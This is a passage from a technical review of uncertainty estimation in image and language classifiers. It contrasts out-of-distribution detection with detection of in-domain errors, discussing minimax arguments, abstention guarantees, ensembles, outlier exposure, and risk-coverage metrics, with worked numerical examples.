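A short calculation shows why the uniform prediction has the lowest worst-case loss. If the true class is k, the Brier score is 1 − 2pₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. An adversary who picks the true class after seeing the prediction will pick the class with the lowest probability. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 0.9 whichever class the adversary picks. A prediction that gives one class 90% and splits the rest evenly has a worst-case loss of 1.79. With K classes, every non-uniform prediction has a higher worst-case loss than the uniform one, because it gives some class a probability below 1/K and has a larger sum of squares.

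Liu and colleagues conclude that a good model must be able to judge, at least implicitly, whether an input is in its domain. They express this as distance awareness. A model is distance aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the entropy, is a monotonic function of

d(x) = E‖x − x′‖²,

the average squared distance from x to the training inputs x′. Ordinary networks offer no guarantee of this. Their confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundaries between classes, so it can be very high for an input that is far from all the training data.

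Their remedy constrains the hidden layers so that distances between features roughly match meaningful distances between inputs, and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. On image and language tasks, a single network with these changes was competitive with an ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adopts the same definition and proves that its method satisfies it under certain conditions.

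The step from domain membership to distance is less rigorous than the minimax proof. With ordinary distance, the average squared distance from x to the training data equals the squared distance from x to their mean plus a constant. If the training data form two tight clusters at −3 and 3, the empty point at 0 has an average squared distance of about 9, while a point inside either cluster has one of about 18. This definition therefore places the empty point closer to the training data than points inside the clusters. The Gaussian process does not have this flaw, because its variance depends mostly on nearby examples, but the definition poorly describes why the method works.

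The proof rests on strong assumptions. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) state in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a longer version of the work, that the proof treats labels outside the domain as adversarial and all classes as distinct in meaning, as when confusing two types of cancer would lead to completely different treatment. It also assumes that the domain and everything outside it do not overlap. They accept that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when the new input is related to a known class, such as a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained to recognize trucks.

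A digit classifier shown the letter "B" illustrates the objection. If the "B" has to be a digit, it is probably an 8, or perhaps a 1 and a 3 squashed together, but it is surely not a 2. A uniform prediction gives 2 the same probability as 8, which ignores what the classifier has learned about shapes. If the classifier instead gives 8 a probability of 80% and splits the rest evenly, its Brier score is 0.04 when the writer meant an 8 and 1.60 when the writer meant another digit. The uniform prediction scores 0.9 either way, so the 80% prediction is better on average if such marks are 8s more than 45% of the time. The uniform prediction is right for someone who expects an adversary, but most odd characters on a form probably do not come from one.

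The writer may also have meant the letter B, in which case no digit is correct. The minimax argument does not really cover this case, because its adversary must choose one of the K classes. A uniform prediction then only lowers the confidence, and with two classes the confidence cannot fall below 50%. If abstaining were 0.6 times as bad as an error, a user who relied on the 50% figure would still answer, even though both answers were wrong.

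For rare, hard groups, the in-domain half of the formula matters most. The proof takes the model's in-domain prediction as given and solves only for the prediction outside the domain, so the hypothetical classifier's misplaced confidence on the rare X-rays would remain unchanged.

### Guarantees for abstention

Goldwasser and colleagues make perhaps the strongest formal case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. They consider a binary classifier trained on one distribution and tested on arbitrary inputs, possibly chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier. Their algorithm, Rejectron, also receives the unlabeled test inputs. It trains a classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects the test inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search.

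With enough data, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm is very likely to make few errors on the test inputs while rejecting few inputs that resemble the training data. The main guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule does not change between training and testing and belongs to a known family of limited complexity. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A version of the algorithm that chooses its rejections without any labels achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly capitals.

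Rejectron checks whether plausible classifiers could disagree about an input's label, so it can accept an unusual input if they all agree. The label-free version checks only for differences between training and test inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject some inputs unnecessarily.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, bring the method closer to Chow's rule by giving abstention a fixed cost, α. Their algorithm considers every classifier in the family that fits the training labels, and chooses abstentions to minimize the worst loss that any of them could imply. The expected loss per input is at most

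α × TV(P, Q) + (2d log₂ 3n)/n,

where d measures the complexity of the family and n is the number of training examples. TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Suppose 10% of the test inputs come from regions missing from training, the rest resemble the training data, and α is 0.1. The first term is then 0.01, which equals the penalty for abstaining on exactly that 10%. Kalai and Kanade's method does at least as well as that policy in the worst case, because it can still answer unfamiliar inputs on which the candidate classifiers agree. They also warn that abstaining wherever the training data leave a label undetermined could mean abstaining on everything, even if the distribution hasn't shifted. In their analysis, the distance between the distributions limits the total loss,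 but the method chooses which inputs to reject based on the loss they could cause.

These guarantees are about averages. With no shift, the first term is zero, but if the second were 0.05, the bound would still allow the classifier to misclassify every member of a group that made up 4% of the inputs.

### Domain uncertainty and the joint distribution

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not enough and propose domain uncertainty as a third category. They represent it by p(x | D), the probability density of an input x given the training data D. A classifier's usual output, p(y | x, D), takes the input for granted and divides probability among the labels. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution,

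p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D),

which they consider the only complete representation of uncertainty. They want the density to be a graded signal, since even within the support some inputs are more central than others. If density also predicted reliability there, it could help with rare groups.

Part of their case is a limit on what an ensemble's disagreement can express. Suppose M models have equal weight. The averaged probability of a label y can be no higher than the highest probability that any member gives it, and no lower than that highest probability divided by M. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the labels gives

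B ≤ H ≤ B + log M, with B = −E[log maxₘ pₘ(y | x)],

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average of the members' own entropies is at least B, so disagreement can add at most log M to it. With five models, this is about 1.61. Two models that are certain of different answers reach the limit for M = 2, which is log 2, or about 0.69. The entropy of a prediction over K classes also cannot exceed log K, however many models there are.

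Aldomà and colleagues infer that epistemic scores can saturate, so that mild and severe shifts look alike. They add that an ensemble can be confidently wrong about an OOD input if all its members extrapolate the same way. The second problem seems more serious, because a bounded score can still rank inputs well, and a perfect membership test could use only the values 0 and 1. A larger ensemble also raises the log M limit on the score, but may not correct a mistake that all members share.

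Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each about 68% accurate. The test set was 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and they repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, and the house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty rose with aleatoric uncertainty, so the two scores did not behave like separate measures of ignorance and noise. When noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images replaced the house numbers, the ensemble was even worse at detecting them, but its accuracy also fell less, so this failure would matter less to a user who cares about error.

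They also removed the most uncertain images from the mixed test set and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was lowest with epistemic uncertainty and higher with aleatoric uncertainty or the model's confidence. It was highest when they multiplied the prediction by the true input density, but no deployed system has access to this density, so the result shows only what an ideal estimate might achieve.

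The mixture also favours domain information, because a classifier of animals and vehicles gets every house number wrong. On 200 house numbers and 800 CIFAR-10 images, a network with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would make 200 errors on the house numbers and about 256 on the CIFAR-10 images. A perfect membership test would raise its accuracy from 54% to 68% by removing all the house numbers, but would leave the other 256 errors, more than half of the total.

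Aldomà and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The density of complex data such as images is very hard to estimate, especially where examples are sparse. The joint distribution also combines several factors, so one cannot tell from a low value whether the input is rare, the labels are noisy or the model is poorly trained.

Multiplying confidence by density can also make a user abstain on the wrong inputs. Suppose the classifier is correctly 60% confident about a common input with a density of 1, and correctly 99% confident about a rare input with a density of 0.05. The products are 0.60 and about 0.05, so a user who rejected low values would reject the rare input first, even though its expected error is 1% and the common input's is 40%. The OOD term in Franc and colleagues' rule instead uses a ratio of two densities, which is high only where OOD inputs are common relative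 to in-domain ones.

### One quantity or two?

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the user has to decide. When the decision is whether to answer or abstain on a single input, membership matters because it affects the expected loss or how far to trust an estimate of that loss. When the decision is about the whole system, such as whether to inspect a new scanner or collect more labels, membership matters even if the predictions are still accurate. A hospital that makes both kinds of decision could reasonably want separate measures of expected loss and membership.

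Researchers still disagree about which probabilities a classifier should report for inputs that the training data don't cover. The minimax argument favours equal probabilities because they protect against the worst labels that could occur, while the "B" example favours using what the classifier has learned about similar shapes. More training data from the same source would not settle this, since the answer depends on what one assumes about the new inputs.

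No such dispute arises for the rare X-rays, because the training distribution includes them.

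## How do expected error and distribution membership come apart?

A toy classifier for cats and dogs shows most of the ways expected error and distribution membership can differ. Its network reduces each picture to two features, a and b. Feature a averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Feature b depends on the camera and stays near 0 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If cats and dogs are equally common, the correct probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + exp(−4a)), which the classifier has learned exactly. The table compares the classifier's confidence on four pictures with a density score, the distance in standard deviations to the centre of the nearest class.

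| Picture | a | b | Distance | Confidence | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat (in-domain) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| A blurry pet that could be either (in-domain) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| A cat from a new type of camera (OOD) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| An airplane with the features of a cat (OOD) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 99.97% | 100% |

The classifier's confidence gives the correct expected error for every picture except the airplane. Distance is much higher for the picture from the new camera, which the classifier almost certainly labels correctly, than for the blurry pet, which it has an even chance of getting wrong. No score computed from a and b can distinguish the airplane from the typical cat.

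### Familiar inputs with high error

Ambiguous pictures are common even in standard datasets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs that researchers usually use to test classifiers. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

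Each photograph has only one official label, which usually comes from the search query that retrieved it. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard and a desk. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 40% to the mouse, 35% to the keyboard and 25% to the desk, and these are the true chances that each was the search term. The expected error is then 60% against the official label, but zero if naming any object in the picture counts as correct. The photograph is in-domain either way, and more training data would not reduce the 60%.

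Li and colleagues use photographs with several valid labels to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Label uncertainty is about which of the listed classes is right, and OOD uncertainty is about whether the input comes from the training distribution. They tested four ImageNet classifiers and a much larger model pretrained on internet photographs. Label uncertainty was much higher on photographs with several valid labels than on other in-domain photographs. Scores based on the logits barely distinguished these photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

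Wrong labels cause a different problem, because they can make a correct classifier look mistaken. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the validation photographs and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong according to the official labels. The relabelling was conclusive for 1,833 of these. Of those, 61% had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1% of all validation photographs. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. A developer who searches for hard groups by collecting shared mistakes may therefore find mostly labelling mistakes, and low uncertainty on those inputs may be justified.

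*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 photographs in the validation set that have no correct label among the 1,000 classes, including one of a fish called a Denison barb that is labelled "electric ray". The paper calls these photographs OOD because of what they show, but they are in-domain by origin, since they came through the same collection process as the rest. They are a rare group, making up 1.3% of the validation set, and their error rate is 100% because every available label misdescribes them.

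Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 scores, including softmax confidence and several density scores. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary validation photographs. The best combination of classifier and score still accepted 64.4% of the 655 in this group, so neither confidence nor distance from the training data identified most of them.

### Unfamiliar inputs with low error

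The toy classifier's logits depend only on a, so the new camera has no effect on its prediction. The last layer of a real network computes a weighted sum of many features for each class. An input can move far from the training data in feature space without changing which sum is largest, and so without changing the prediction.

Developers try to keep a model's predictions stable under harmless changes, such as moving an object within the frame. Li and colleagues point out that common network designs and training methods serve this goal, which conflicts with using the same predictions to detect such changes. They recommend deciding in advance whether a system should handle a given change or flag it, and suggest that many users would rather have a model that works on images from another hospital than one that only reports them as different.

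Detectors designed to flag new classes often reject correct predictions. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each rejected 75% of the photographs from new classes. At these thresholds, all seven rejected a significantly larger share of correct predictions on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions than on ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain sentence pairs, softmax confidence also accepted 95.6% of the pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. Softmax confidence therefore failed completely as a test of membership. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so low uncertainty is appropriate for the pairs BART labels correctly, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many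 of those there are.

Changes to the inputs can make predictions unreliable even when the set of classes stays the same. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some of these changes make the task ill-posed, and that a system should then discard the prediction instead of trying to generalize. A scan too dark for anyone to read would be an example. The high expected error on such inputs is a good reason to reject them, but that reason does not apply to the cat from the new camera. *TrustLoRA* (2025), like Averly and Chao, aims to accept inputs with changed appearances only when the classifier classifies them correctly.

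### Confident answers about new classes

An uncertainty score should be high for inputs from new classes, such as the COVID-19 scans, whether it is meant to track membership or error. But the network may never have learned the features that distinguish the new class.

Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of new photographs from these classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, because cats can be separated from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates them from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, the usual density score based on the nearest class, had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

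Confidence can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on automobiles and trucks, its confidence that dogs were trucks was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. Larger classifiers trained on all of ImageNet were so confident about pictures of striped patterns that scores based on logits detected these pictures as OOD at about chance. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

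*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains how classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures, can lose the features that distinguish that kind from others. The features that set tissue slides apart from other pictures are the same for every class of tissue, so they do not help predict the class. Training rewards the network only for separating the classes, and the averages of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions. On six of eight datasets, the variation in a network's 2,048 features was concentrated in roughly as many directions as there were classes. A picture of something else may differ from the training data mainly along directions that the network has suppressed.

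Their remedy is to train the network to reproduce some of the features of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a wide range of images, after removing the part that separates the classes. With this training, the share of images of other kinds accepted by distance-based scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. This counts against the strongest reading of Li and colleagues' claim that the problem has no simple fix, although the remedy depends on a model trained on much more than the training set. New classes within the same kind of image remain hard to detect. DINOv2's own features accepted 81% of images from these classes, but only 1% of images of other kinds.

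### What the oracle measures

Detection can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses it poorly. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate in-domain features from those of a particular OOD dataset. An ordinary detector trains without OOD examples, so they treat the oracle's AUROC on new images from the same two sources as the best that any feature-based score could achieve. If the oracle reaches 0.94, they regard the missing 0.06 as irreducible. With four ImageNet classifiers, even the oracle could not fully separate the harder OOD datasets from ImageNet.

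In a second experiment, Li and colleagues estimated how much performance detectors lose by measuring distance along the wrong directions. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the in-domain and OOD features together. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

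But nobody can choose these directions without the OOD data. In one of the transformers, the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures (images of surface patterns) and iNaturalist (wildlife photographs). A detector's features have to be weighted before anyone knows which kind of OOD input it will receive.

The oracle's remaining error is best understood as the overlap that a linear classifier can't separate using one network's features, so "irreducible" is a little too strong. If in-domain features lay at −2 and 2 and OOD features at 0, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while a rule that flagged values near 0 would be perfect. Another network might also extract more useful features from the same images.

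The oracle's results are also too optimistic, because it is fitted and tested on the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted similar linear classifiers to the features of 11 ImageNet networks. The average AUROC was 0.989 on new images from the OOD dataset used for fitting, but fell to 0.917 when they fitted the classifier on other OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a distance-based score that used no OOD data. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference to these results, so the restriction to linear classifiers probably matters little in this setting.

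These results support Li and colleagues' finding that useful directions do not transfer between OOD datasets. They also change how to interpret the gap between detector and oracle, because much of it comes from dataset-specific information that a deployed detector could not have.

A flawed benchmark can also exaggerate the failure. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated an OOD detector for document images with an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly OOD documents were memos, but the network's training data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A gap like the one Li and colleagues describe remained across 19 settings without this flaw. A linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached an AUROC of at least 0.87 in every setting, and no detector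 without those labels closed the gap.

### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove the problem, because they measure doubt about labels caused by limited data. As in-domain data accumulate, the plausible models come to agree. If agreement were a sign of membership, no input would count as out-of-distribution (OOD) once the training set was large enough. They tested this using a linear layer on fixed features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible layers narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

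This argument is less secure for whole networks than for a linear layer. In the toy example, suppose b were always exactly 0 in training. Even unlimited in-domain data would not determine the weight on b, so ensemble members could keep different weights and disagree about pictures from the new camera. More data makes plausible models agree everywhere only if it determines their outputs everywhere. But this disagreement would not help with the airplane, because its features match those of a typical cat in every member that computes a and b.

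Outlier exposure adds OOD examples to the training set and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. The loss is

L = (loss on training examples) + α × (loss on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target),

where α sets the weight of the outliers. This builds in the uniform prediction that the minimax argument recommends outside the training domain. Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they had used. It also reduced accuracy on images with changed appearances by more than 10%. From the standpoint of expected error, the method had turned some easy unfamiliar inputs into hard ones.

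Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Scale improves OOD detection, but slowly. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. Its oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did worse. With the same model, the best of four logit-based scores accepted 44.8% of ImageNet-OOD photographs at the usual threshold.

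Rozumnyi and colleagues later reported much better results with a model called EVA02-L, which accepted only 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD photographs and 1.2% of a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist. These figures use the best of 21 scores for each dataset, and choosing it requires OOD data. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. Li and colleagues had already found that models with this training performed much better, which they attribute to exposure to similar images. The improvement is useful to anyone who can train on such a broad collection, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained only on its own classes can detect images from other classes.

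Rozumnyi and colleagues used the 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set to test models that match images to text. When they gave the models the correct names of the 522 things in the photographs as alternatives to the ImageNet classes, the best model accepted only 6% of the photographs as belonging to an ImageNet class. When the alternatives were names that a language model had guessed from the ImageNet classes, it accepted 51.3%. This suggests that the model's features contained most of the information needed to reject the photographs, but that using this information required the correct names.

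Modelling the density of the training data directly doesn't solve this, since OOD inputs can lie where that density is high, as in Zhang and Wischik's example of the narrow bell curve. Density also depends on how finely a model divides its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, an average dog breed accounts for 0.05% of the pictures and an average cat breed for 5%. A density model that distinguishes breeds would assign dogs a density 100 times lower than cats, even though a classifier might recognize both equally well. A model that distinguishes only dogs from cats would assign both the same density, but it would fail to flag a rare breed that the classifier gets wrong.

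### Label uncertainty as a guide to error

Li and colleagues conclude that OOD detection should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This follows if the goal is to determine membership in the training distribution. Someone who wants uncertainty to track expected error might also cite their evidence that label uncertainty is a poor test of membership. But that evidence does not show that label uncertainty tracks error well, because the experiments compare scores on in-domain and OOD inputs rather than on right and wrong predictions.

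A score can do poorly at either failure detection or OOD detection and have almost any result on the other. Suppose a classifier errs on 30 of 100 in-domain inputs and 30 of 100 OOD inputs. A score of 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer would have an AUROC of 1 for failure detection and 0.5 for OOD detection, while a random score would have 0.5 for both.

Some of the examples count against confidence as a measure of error. When a network is nearly certain that a dog is a truck, its confidence implies an expected error near 0, but the true value is 1. The photographs with several labels are harder to interpret, since high uncertainty about them is appropriate if only the official label counts as correct but excessive if naming any visible object does. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based scores were better than confidence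 at detecting OOD inputs but worse at detecting failures, which suggests that confidence can carry information about error that distance lacks.

Overlapping features can cause the same problem inside the training distribution. If a network has not learned to recognize the signs of a rare disease, it may give scans that show the disease nearly the same features as healthy scans, and both distance and confidence will then make them look safe. Unlike the dogs, these scans appear in the training data with their correct labels, so learning to recognize them would lower the training loss. But it may lower the loss only slightly when the group makes up a few percent of the data, especially if a simpler cue works for nearly everyone else.

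## Do scores that detect unfamiliar inputs also detect errors?

Researchers can test this by scoring each input once and comparing the score with both the failure label and the outlier label. In most of these comparisons, scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs are no better than plain softmax confidence at ranking in-domain errors, and often worse.

### Errors on medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets covering colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinas. The scores included softmax confidence, ensembles, several methods that average over plausible versions of one network, and two scores based on distances between features. Of the last two, DUQ measures how far an input is from the centre of each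 class, and TrustScore compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class.

No score consistently beat softmax confidence at separating errors from correct predictions. Confidence had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, where chance would give 0.5. But with a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions, every score missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. Ensembles raised accuracy, from 66.3% to 68.2% on the kidney cells, but didn't consistently separate errors better. TrustScore did much worse than confidence on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features.

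Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better OOD detection does not necessarily improve detection of in-domain errors. Their experiments tested only in-domain error detection, and they relied on earlier studies for evidence that the scores succeed at OOD detection. One of their datasets also mixes the two tasks, because the colon slides used for testing came from different clinical centres than those used for training and were therefore OOD by origin.

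### The risk-coverage curve

Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC because it measures ranking separately from accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues see this as a weakness, since some methods change the classifier as well as the score. If a method made the classifier commit extra errors that were all easy to spot, it could raise the AUROC while making the system worse. They prefer the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage and is the subject of Hofman and colleagues' theorem. The curve's average height is the AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), and lower is better.

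Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets three wrong. Two scores each rank the predictions from most to least trusted, and the table shows where the errors appear in each ranking.

| | Positions of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1, 9 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Score B | 5, 6 and 8 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

With score A, a system that answers only its most trusted input gets it wrong, so its selective risk is 100%. The risk falls to 50% if the system answers two inputs and to 20% if it answers five. Averaging over all ten levels of coverage gives an AURC of 0.32, of which the error in first place accounts for 0.29. Score B makes no errors on its four most trusted inputs, and its average is 0.18. B therefore has a much lower, and therefore better, AURC, although A is better at ranking errors below correct predictions.

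Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose replacing the selective risk with a generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs, including those the system declined to answer. With score A, the generalized risk is 10% at every level of coverage from one input to eight. Its average is the AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), which slightly favours A. On a large test set,

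AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the classifier's accuracy and the AUROC is for failure detection. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers it. It equals half the probability that, of two randomly chosen predictions, either both are wrong or only the more trusted one is.

Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is the right number to give a patient whose scan has passed the confidence threshold. They object to averaging it over thresholds, as the AURC does, because the few errors among the highest-ranked predictions then dominate. In a test set of 10,000, an error on the top-ranked prediction adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error halfway down the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

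When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method got a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and worse ranking, mostly because the other method's 446 failures included a handful of confident ones. The images in that handful were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC's extra weight on confident mistakes might suit someone worried about such mistakes on a rare group, but much of that weight could fall on labelling mistakes instead.

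### Confidence and distance under different shifts

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research communities on six image datasets, both in-domain and under a range of shifts. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained to classify CIFAR-100 images. It compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, using AURC multiplied by 1,000. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the share of wrong answers differs between rows.

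| Test inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Sub-classes held out of training | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Confidence was better on the first three tests, and distance was better on two of the three tests with new classes. Across all datasets, scores based on softmax probabilities were best or nearly best for in-domain errors and for changes that preserve the label. Scores from OOD research did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

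A score that uses the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability shows how this trade-off can arise. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another has logits of 6, 0 and 0. The first image gets the higher score because its largest logit is higher. But its softmax confidence is only 73%, because its top two logits are close, while the second image's confidence is 99.5%. The size of the logits may indicate how strongly an image shows the features the network has learned, which helps to detect new classes, but the differences between logits matter more for detecting in-domain errors. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments with a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, using the largest logit improved the result for new classes from TinyImageNet from 321 to 270, but worsened the in-domain result from 70.2 to 87.6.

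The study also found a numerical problem that may have made confidence look worse in earlier work. At the usual 32-bit precision, very high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of confidence for failure detection from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than those claimed for most new scores.

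*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used both AURC and AUGRC to evaluate 22 scores on networks trained on four small or medium-sized image datasets. It used CLIP's features to sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting in-domain errors for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For the convolutional network, scores based on the size of the logits did best on near OOD inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as inputs became less similar to the training data. For the transformer, many of the best OOD scores measured the part of an input's features that a compact description of the training features could not reproduce.

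Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could partly predict which OOD scores would suit a network from the arrangement of its training features, without any OOD data. Their method worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet models and on the transformers, its shortlist of scores did about as well as a random one of the same length.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

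Many of these results come from small images, but *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, as well as 19 on CIFAR-10. For OOD detection on ImageNet, half of the test images were ordinary and half had mild corruptions such as noise or blur. The best detector was a version of the Mahalanobis distance, but it could not separate right from wrong predictions on ordinary images. It was the only method fitted to corruptions of that severity, and it lost its advantage at the next severity level. A similar density score called DDU was the worst OOD detector, with an AUROC of 0.675, so density scores can do poorly even at the task they suit.

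Most other methods scored within 0.014 AUROC of plain confidence at detecting in-domain errors. Two "evidential" methods, which train a network to report a distribution over possible class probabilities, did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate. The advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required the classifiers to have similar accuracy. Across methods, performance on measures of error, calibration and noise was somewhat correlated, while performance at OOD detection was less correlated with the rest.

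As the corruptions on ImageNet became more severe, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for failure detection hardly changed for any method except the Mahalanobis distance. This is encouraging for using uncertainty to track error under shift, but on CIFAR-10 failure detection deteriorated along with accuracy. The order of the methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of 13 tasks, which is a reason for caution about small-image benchmarks.

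*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) offers an explanation for why methods differ little on selective prediction. Scores computed from the same accurate model tend to reject similar inputs, and even when they reject different ones, accuracy on the remaining inputs barely changes. OOD detection separated the methods in that study more clearly. That makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a method that clearly wins at OOD detection may still do almost nothing to reduce a user's errors.

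### What a perfect membership test would miss

The weakness of current OOD detectors is only part of the explanation. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector using the known origin of each image. They paired each of 27 OOD test sets with two network designs, giving 54 scenarios. The OOD images belonged to new classes, had changes such as blur, or had small alterations designed to cause errors (adversarial attacks).

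In most scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the errors it missed were on in-domain inputs. With blurred or otherwise altered images, it tended to miss more and also rejected many correct predictions. For example, one network was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 80.4% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

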